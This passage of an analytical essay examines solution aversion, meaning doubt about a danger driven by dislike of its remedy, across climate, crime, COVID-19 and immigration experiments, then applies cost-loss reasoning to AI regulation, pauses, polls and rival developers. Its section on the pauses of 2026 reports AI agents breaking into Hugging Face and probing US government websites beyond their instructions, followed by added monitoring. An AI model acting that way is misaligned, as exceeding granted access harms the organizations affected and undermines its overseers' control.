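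People who doubt a danger because they dislike paying for the remedy count its cost twice. Suppose a flood barrier costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000, and the chance of a flood is 80 percent. The barrier is worth building at any chance above 50 percent, and that threshold already takes its price into account. A homeowner who lowers his estimate to 40 percent because he dislikes the expense won't build it, which costs him $30,000 on average.

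When a response is expensive, people who talk themselves out of the danger respond too rarely, whereas partial adjustment leads people to respond too often. Bolton and Katok's students had little room to doubt the danger when they saw its exact probability in every round. Warnings about the climate or crime leave much more room for doubt.

### Regulation, markets and belief in warming

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people often deny a problem because they object to the solutions associated with it. They ran four studies, the first three on why Republicans in the United States doubt environmental science more than Democrats do, and the fourth on crime. Each experiment had 120 to 188 participants, according to Duke Today (2014), the news site of the researchers' university.

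In the climate experiment, participants read a scientific estimate of how much the Earth would warm this century. Some read a version that emphasized a carbon tax or other government regulation as the remedy, and others read one that emphasized the free market, for example through new green technology. Participants then said how much warming they expected. According to the science news site IFLScience, only 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation expected at least as much warming as the scientists did, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. Democrats' agreement did not depend on the remedy.

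The gap of 33 percentage points is large but uncertain, because the sample was small. If each version had 30 Republican readers, for instance, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 10 to 56 points. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. The percentages also don't show how far beliefs moved. Someone who expected slightly less warming than the scientists counted as disagreeing, just like someone who expected none, so a modest shift in many people's estimates could greatly change the share who agreed.

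The wording of the question may have caused some of the difference. How much the Earth warms depends partly on what governments do, so a reader who expected strict regulation might reasonably predict less warming. But Democrats should have reasoned the same way, and their agreement didn't change. Asking how much the Earth would warm if nobody did anything would avoid the problem.

Campbell and Kay's study of crime makes it harder to attribute the results to something peculiar to Republicans or to climate science. It concerned violence by home intruders, and the proposed remedy was either tighter or looser gun control. According to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), liberals, who favoured gun control, were much more worried about intruders when they read that gun control would reduce the violence than when they read that it would increase it.

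Campbell explained to IFLScience that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." A carbon tax raises the next fuel bill, while most of the warming it prevents is decades away. In the seat belt campaigns, people didn't change their behaviour in response to a remote danger, but here their dislike of the remedy seems to have changed what they believed.

### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

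The largest of the follow-up experiments described here concerned COVID-19. *Not My Pandemic* reports on 438 Americans, 206 of them Republican or leaning Republican, who each watched a one-minute video in September 2020. One video stressed strict government policies against the virus and the other market competition. Neither named a specific measure. Both ended with expert projections that 280,000 Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases.

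Conservatives who watched the video about government gave lower estimates than conservatives who watched the one about markets, while liberals' estimates hardly differed. This matches the climate experiment, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers measured political ideology and enthusiasm for free markets separately, and tested each against both projections. Ideology changed the videos' effect only for the lower projection, and enthusiasm for free markets only for the higher one, so two of the four tests supported the pattern. The researchers also dropped 173 of the 611 people they had recruited because they didn't finish or failed attention checks.

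Liberals reacted to the videos differently. Those who saw the market video were less willing to support one remedy, emergency authorization of COVID-19 vaccines, perhaps because it involves looser regulation. But they didn't think the virus was any less deadly.

A master's thesis on immigration, Brookfield's *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy* (2016), is less encouraging. Brookfield gave participants an article about the mistreatment of undocumented workers in the United States. According to the article, 63 percent of injured workers had received little or no care and 40 percent had reported that employers withheld their wages. Participants then read either a lenient or a strict proposal to legalize such workers. Brookfield expected conservatives to dislike the lenient version and therefore to play down the harm. He reminded participants of the experts' figures and asked for their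 own estimates.

The first study had 50 students and the second had 243 people recruited online. The table shows how much higher conservatives' estimates were after the strict proposal than after the lenient one. These differences are calculated from Brookfield's regressions for people one standard deviation more conservative than average on economic questions. Solution aversion predicts positive numbers. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

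| Estimate | 50 students | 243 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Injured workers without proper care | +13 points (4 to 22) | −4 points (−11 to 2) |
| Workers who suffered wage theft | +1 point (−11 to 13) | −1 point (−7 to 4) |

One of the two measures showed a sizeable effect among the students, but the effect disappeared in a sample nearly five times as large. Brookfield suggests that the second study may have failed because conservatives liked the strict proposal no more than liberals did. But solution aversion depends on which proposal conservatives preferred. By his figures, they rated the strict one about a point higher than the other on a seven-point scale, yet the remedy they liked less did not make them more doubtful about the problem.

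Brookfield did find that conservatives who disliked the strict proposal gave lower estimates of harm. Each additional point of support went with an estimate about 5 points higher for untreated injuries and 4 points higher for wage theft. He interprets this as a variant of solution aversion, but he measured support rather than assigning it, so the estimates could have influenced support instead. Someone who thinks that few workers are mistreated has less reason to support a law to help them. The same problem affects any survey which finds that opponents of a climate tax doubt climate change. Only experiments that assign the remedy at random can show that it changed the belief.

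Together, these experiments make it likely that disliking a remedy sometimes makes people less inclined to believe in the danger. They don't establish how large the effect is or which subjects it applies to. Brookfield thinks the effect may be weaker on complicated issues where people aren't sure what their own political side would say.

### Raising the price without changing the remedy

All of these experiments varied the kind of remedy. A conservative might object to regulation on principle even if it were free, but accept an expensive market scheme. The experiments therefore show what happens when a remedy conflicts with people's values, which isn't quite the same as having a high response cost.

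In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to compare imaginary agreements. Several features of the agreements varied at random, including the monthly cost to an average household. Support fell as this cost rose, and people in the four countries responded similarly to changes in the agreements.

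Support for a climate agreement can fall as its cost rises even if nobody doubts climate change. Suppose that people support an agreement whenever they think its benefits are worth more than its cost, and that their estimates of the benefits are spread evenly between $0 and $200 a month. Then 75 percent will support it at a cost of $50 a month, and 50 percent will at $100. Support falls by 5 points for every extra $10, while everyone's belief in the danger stays the same.

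If the higher price also makes people think the danger 10 percent less likely, the benefits they see fall to between $0 and $180, and support at $100 is 44 percent. Of the total fall of 31 points in support, 25 come from weighing the cost and 6 from doubting the danger. A survey that asked only about support would measure the total fall but couldn't separate the two causes. Experimenters could separate them by varying only the household cost and then asking how much warming people expected. Researchers studying safety equipment in the laboratory could add a similar question when they put the gloves further away.

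Even if support falls only because people weigh the cost, it may fall too little or too much. Unlike the students in the cost-loss game, people judging a climate agreement have to decide for themselves what they stand to lose and what less warming is worth to people in other countries and later generations. Researchers can't detect partial adjustment from people's answers without also measuring those values.

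### Doubting that the remedy works

People can fully accept a danger and still oppose a remedy because they think it won't work. A remedy that prevents only half of the loss is worth its price only if the risk is at least twice as high as it would need to be to justify paying the same price for a remedy that prevents all of it.

*Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, a survey experiment about alcohol, tobacco and food, found that belief in a policy's effectiveness best predicted support for it. Yet evidence that the policies worked raised support by only three to five percentage points, and most participants still said that the policy they had read about wouldn't be effective. The researchers suggest that people may first decide whether they like a policy and then judge its effectiveness to match, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence for this.

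Dislike of a remedy may distort people's beliefs about the danger or about whether the remedy works. A smoker who opposes a tobacco tax might say that smoking isn't so dangerous, or that the tax won't make anyone quit. The second answer lets him keep his opinion of the tax without disputing any medical evidence, so researchers who ask only about the danger could miss the effect. If they ask only about the policy, they could mistake doubt that the tax works for doubt about the danger.

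### Messengers who gain from the remedy

Listeners also have good reason to be wary when the person warning them profits from their response. Like the black-swamp gremlins in Ugarov and colleagues' experiment, a salesman who recommends flood barriers to every customer gives no information about who needs them.

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his house is in danger of flooding. An independent surveyor warns 90 percent of the owners who are in danger and 10 percent of those who aren't, so a warning from her should raise his estimate to 79 percent. A salesman warns 95 percent of the owners in danger and 70 percent of the others, so a warning from him should raise it only to 37 percent.

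Distrust can therefore justify ignoring a warning, but even if the salesman warned everybody, the homeowner's estimate should stay at 30 percent. If a warning lowers the estimate, the drop needs another explanation, unless the messenger warns more often when there is no danger. The homeowner should also discount the warning by the same amount whether or not he minds buying a barrier, because his feelings about the expense are not evidence about the salesman's honesty.

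Distrust may account for part of Campbell and Kay's result. A Republican who read about warming alongside a carbon tax might have suspected that the text's writer wanted the tax for other reasons. Experimenters could reduce that suspicion by having one source describe the danger and an unconnected source propose the remedy.

*Controversy matters* tested for distrust more directly. Participants read a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr. Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version Wilson only described the dangers, in another he proposed a law to warn the public about them, and in a third he proposed a law to regulate and mandate solutions. The scientific information on each topic was the same in all three versions, so comparing them isolates the effect of his advocacy on his credibility. But Wilson had no obvious financial interest in any of the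 laws, so the comparison tests distrust of advocates, not of people who profit.

People's earlier beliefs complicate all such tests, since it is reasonable to doubt a source that contradicts what one has good reason to think. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem. For each factual question, he took the value that a person thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below, and presented them with a source that said this value was too high or too low. People should have found the two messages equally believable, whatever their politics. Instead, their trust in a source depended on whether its message suited their political views, on subjects including climate change, crime, immigration and gun laws. This is stronger evidence than the other experiments give that motives distort how people judge information. But Thaler did not vary a remedy, so his experiment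 can't show whether the distortion comes from disliking what would have to be done.

### Asking for a second opinion

The column in the Bangor Daily News compares solution aversion to a patient who faces a gruelling treatment and starts to question the diagnosis. Seeking a second opinion is sensible then, and it is worth more when the treatment is worse. Suppose the diagnosis has a 90 percent chance of being right, and leaving the illness untreated would do 100 units of harm. If the treatment does 2 units of harm, a perfect second opinion is worth 0.2 units, because it has a one in ten chance of sparing the patient the treatment. If the treatment does 60 units of harm, the second opinion is worth 6.

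A burdensome remedy is thus a reason to check the evidence more carefully. But until the second opinion arrives, the patient should still think the diagnosis has a 90 percent chance of being right. Among many such patients, the second opinion will confirm the illness for nine in ten and rule it out for the rest, so their average belief should still be 90 percent afterwards. That average will fall if patients keep asking for opinions until one doctor says they are healthy, and then stop.

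## AI risk warnings that call for regulation or a pause

Many people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe want governments to regulate its development or developers to pause it. The experiments don't show that people generally respond too little to warnings when responding is expensive, so they don't establish that people will respond too little to these warnings, though the expense of regulation or a pause may have that effect. The cost of acting on a warning about AI also depends on the remedy and on who pays for it.

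### Expensive compared with what

When protection was expensive in the cost-loss game, students who saw the probability bought protection too often, as partial adjustment predicts. If people treated AI regulation the same way, they would accept it too readily. Solution aversion would make them less willing to accept it, and so would reluctance to leave the default, as long as the default is to keep developing AI. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is strongest for AI.

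Whether "expensive" refers to the price alone or to the price relative to the loss also matters. A $1 trillion pause is cheap if it prevents a $50 trillion loss, because the break-even probability is only 2 percent. Someone who adjusts only halfway from 50 percent to 2 percent won't support the pause until the risk reaches 26 percent, so they under-respond to risks between 2 and 26 percent. If the pause prevented a loss of only $1.25 trillion, the break-even probability would be 80 percent, and the same person would support it too soon, at 65 percent.

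Partial adjustment therefore gives reason to expect under-response to AI warnings only if the possible loss is many times the cost of preventing it. Salting virtual roads was a mild case of this, and students there named thresholds that were too high on average.

Voters also face a different decision from the students, who paid for their own protection and saw the result within seconds. A voter who supports AI regulation shares its cost with millions of people, has almost no effect on whether it happens, and may never find out whether it prevented any harm.

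People sometimes accept large costs to reduce a danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) points out that Americans cut back their economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, at a cost of nearly 4 percent of GDP, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim this was the right amount. People could also see others dying of COVID-19, whereas an AI catastrophe remains a forecast.

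### Remedies that remove only part of the risk

Few people would claim that AI regulation removes the whole risk, so the cost-loss rule should count only the part that it does remove. If $e$ is that share, the remedy is worth its cost when

$$p \times e \times L > C$$

The break-even probability is therefore $C/(eL)$.

The table applies the rule to invented figures. The loss and the cost are in years of average income per person.

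| Case | $p$ | $e$ | $L$ | $C$ | $p \times e \times L$ | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 5% | 20% | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Danger less likely | 1% | 20% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Remedy less effective | 5% | 5% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Smaller loss | 5% | 20% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| More expensive remedy | 5% | 20% | 100 | 2 | 1.0 | No |
| Danger less likely, cheaper remedy | 1% | 20% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |

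Changing any one of the four starting estimates by a factor of four or five reverses the answer, and reasonable people disagree about each by at least that much. Two people who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent can therefore disagree about a pause without either ignoring the warning.

The likelihood of a catastrophe gets the most attention. According to Jones, the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The effectiveness of a pause or regulation, $e$, may be even harder to estimate. A pause reduces the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, and may otherwise just postpone the danger. Regulation in one country could increase the risk if it gave the lead to less careful developers elsewhere, which would make $e$ negative.

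The cost also varies widely between remedies. Requiring companies to test a model before release might delay it by a few weeks. A long pause would also delay whatever medical treatments and economic growth AI might bring. The rule slightly overstates this cost, because a catastrophe would have destroyed many of those benefits anyway.

### What economists think prevention is worth

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much Americans should spend on making it less likely to kill everyone. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per head of about $85,000. This figure excludes any value in the lives of future generations.

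In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. The optimal spending in his model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
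| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

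These results, from the March 2025 version of the paper, seem too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but count ten years of spending as one. If all ten years count, the first dollar spent in the baseline case brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the best policy is to spend nothing. The recommendations of 8.3 and 15.8 percent of GDP would then apply to initial risks of 5 and 10 percent, instead of 0.5 and 1 percent.

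Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. He suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified if there is a 1 percent risk within the next two decades, depending on how effective the spending is. That comes to about $85,000 per person over 20 years, which is less than the $100,000 that removing the whole risk would be worth. If the spending removed only a third of the risk, it would cost more than twice what it was worth. The case for large spending therefore depends on the spending being very effective, the risk being closer to the AI researchers' median estimates, or future generations being counted.

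In Jones's model, society pays for safety work while development continues, so these results don't show whether a pause is worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether society should develop transformative AI at all. They find that even if it raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, society should accept it only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. They also find that if nobody can stop development, society should pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid extinction risks of about 1 percent. This second result assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so that $e$ is 1.

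In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones reached a more permissive answer. He found that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. An economist measuring under-response to a call for a pause would therefore have to choose between benchmarks that imply very different policies.

### Surveys that mention a cost

When pollsters mention no cost, most Americans usually say that AI is developing too fast. The share was 63 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 64 percent in a poll by the Associated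 Press and the research organization NORC. In a September poll described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), only half of voters agreed.

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed, and mentioned the possible drawbacks of caution. Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll from that year, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* gives the answers of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025.

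| Source | Cautious option | Fast option | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| The Daily Beast | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite possible errors | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage its risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |

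Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a similar result among 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might let China take the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

More people chose caution in the three polls in the table than said AI was developing too fast in polls that mentioned no cost. The questions also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that naming a cost makes caution more popular. People who think AI is developing at about the right speed can say so in the polls that mention no cost, but the polls in the table make them choose between caution and speed. Few people want to choose the speed option when it mentions errors or fewer safety rules.

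If 64 percent of Americans think that AI is developing too fast, slower progress may not be a drawback to most respondents, and many would presumably welcome it. Asking those people whether they would accept safety rules "even if" AI develops more slowly doesn't require them to give up anything they want. A better question would mention the loss of something they do want, such as a higher income or an earlier cure for a disease, but none of these polls offered a choice with a stated loss of income.

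Falling behind China is a more convincing cost, though people disagree about how much it matters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* describes a Pew survey in which only 43 percent called it extremely or very important. The different scales could account for much of this gap.

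People may also doubt that they have to choose between slowing AI down and staying ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults. Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough. A person who believes that either condition holds can choose strict rules in a poll without accepting that the country will lose its lead.

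Measured support for holding back advanced AI depends heavily on the question asked and the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports forced choices by 1,007 likely voters from online panels. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, won by 63 to 17 percent against no regulation but lost by 66 to 21 percent against mandatory safety standards. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

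Voters who prefer standards to a ban may be weighing response costs sensibly, since standards would give up fewer of AI's benefits. They may also think standards would work better, or prefer a compromise between two extremes. The survey can't separate these reasons, because the options differed in more than response cost.

The institute campaigns for caution, and the wording of its questions can favor that side. In a 2024 poll reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose that approach over moving as fast as possible. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF similarly criticizes another pollster, Blue Rose Research, for telling people the economy was "already rigged for the elite"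 before measuring their views on AI.

Respondents give up nothing by answering even a well-worded question, so these majorities show that caution is popular but not how much people would give up for it.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Testing whether a costly remedy makes people less likely to heed a warning about AI requires giving everyone the same warning and varying only the remedy's cost. No published experiment appears to have done this, although several have come close.

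In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were responsible, and whether the rules were national or international. None of these features was the proposal's cost, but researchers could fairly easily vary that too, as Bechtel and Scheve did with the monthly household cost of climate agreements.

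*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different dangers on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. A warning about extinction may suggest a more drastic remedy than a warning about jobs, which could partly explain its poor result. But the warnings also differed in how likely and how familiar the dangers seemed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the remedy's cost.

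Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closer to varying the cost. They showed some of their 2,142 American participants a message about AI's benefits for the environment, which lowered support for regulation. The message may have raised the perceived cost of regulation, since regulation could delay those benefits. But it may also have persuaded people that AI does less environmental harm, which would lower the perceived danger instead.

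In a cleaner experiment, researchers could describe the same AI danger and safety law to everyone, but vary whether the law would cost the average household $5, $50 or $200 a month. Participants would then say whether they supported the law, how likely they thought the danger was, and how much of it they thought the law would prevent. The last two answers would show whether a higher cost changed people's beliefs or only their support.

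To detect under-response, researchers would also need to ask how much participants would pay to avoid the danger if it were certain. They could then apply the rule to each person's own estimates and compare the result with that person's support for regulation or a pause. Rougher answers would not be precise enough. In the survey behind The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a third of Americans said that AI carried a "high risk" of human extinction. Some may have meant 1 percent and others 50 percent, and they may have had little faith in any remedy.

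### Who paid for the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported in August that OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it improved security and monitoring.

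OpenAI paused training again in September after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses. It resumed on October 1 after cutting off internet access for the training of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Later that month, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

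OpenAI bore most of the immediate burden of both pauses, through delayed training and new security measures. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. Customers may also have waited longer for new models.

Much of the benefit went to other people. UA.News reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, and organizations like these have the most to gain from preventing a repeat. A company that pays the whole cost of a pause but would suffer only part of the loss has a reason to pause less than it should. For example, if a pause costs a company 1 unit and prevents an average loss of 10, it is well worth it for society. But if only 5 percent of that loss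 would fall on the company, pausing saves it just half a unit, so it is better off carrying on.

OpenAI paused anyway, perhaps because further incidents would have damaged its reputation or brought stricter laws. The pauses also came after incidents, so they show that a company will bear some cost once its systems have caused trouble. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a warning about something that has never happened.

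President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development, which would have a much higher response cost. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. According to Boston 25 News, he also thinks fears about AI are exaggerated. Under the rule, either a low estimate of the danger or a high estimate of the response cost could justify his refusal, if the estimate were right. His public remarks can't show whether his dislike of slowing down made him doubt the danger.

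Trump did accept a less burdensome response that week, when he agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. The economic cost of a national slowdown would have fallen mainly on companies, their investors and people waiting for AI's benefits, while any catastrophe would have harmed everyone. Trump also risks losing political support, since 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported.

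### When rivals carry on

A developer who pauses alone may lose customers to a rival and only slightly reduce the total danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which examines the belief that countries must give up safety rules to keep up with rivals, cites a model of this problem. In the model, taking precautions has a cost, and developers who skip them move faster.

In this example with invented figures, two companies each create half of a 10 percent risk of losing 100. Pausing costs a company 3 if both pause and 6 if it pauses alone. The table shows one company's average total cost, including the possible loss.

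| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 11 |
| Company carries on | 5 | 10 |

The company should pause if its rival pauses, because 3 is less than 5, and carry on if its rival carries on, because 10 is less than 11. The company's estimate of the danger and its concern about it are the same in both cases. An observer who saw the company carry on might think it had ignored the warning, even though it would have paused if its rival had.

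The outlook is worse if each company counts only half of the loss because the rest would fall on other people. If the rival pauses, carrying on costs a company 2.5 and pausing costs it 3. If the rival carries on, the costs are 5 and 8.5. Each company therefore does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both paused. A warning alone would not solve this, even if both companies firmly believed it, but an agreement that each could check and enforce would.

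This may explain why the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, according to Boston 25 News, even though each company could slow down without the other. Companies also have less admirable reasons to want a general slowdown. A company running short of money or computing power, for example, would benefit if its competitors had to stop too.

Rivalry between countries works similarly. If China kept developing AI, an American pause might remove little of the danger and give up the lead that Trump wants to protect. If China also paused, the US would give up less and the danger would fall further. Trump's refusal therefore depends partly on a prediction about China, and someone who rejects that prediction may agree with him about everything else.

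Rivals' behaviour is one reason nobody can tell from the events of 2026 whether the response was too small. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short if two more weeks would have reduced the average loss by more than they cost. Finding out would require knowing how likely a serious accident was when training resumed, what the company's engineers would have fixed in the extra time, and what its competitors would have done. Neither a later accident nor years without one would prove whether OpenAI had waited long enough, since a small risk can be worth taking and still end badly, and a large one can end well. In the cost-loss game, Bolton and Katok had set the probability of a loss themselves, so they could see that a student had made a mistake even in a round where the loss never came.
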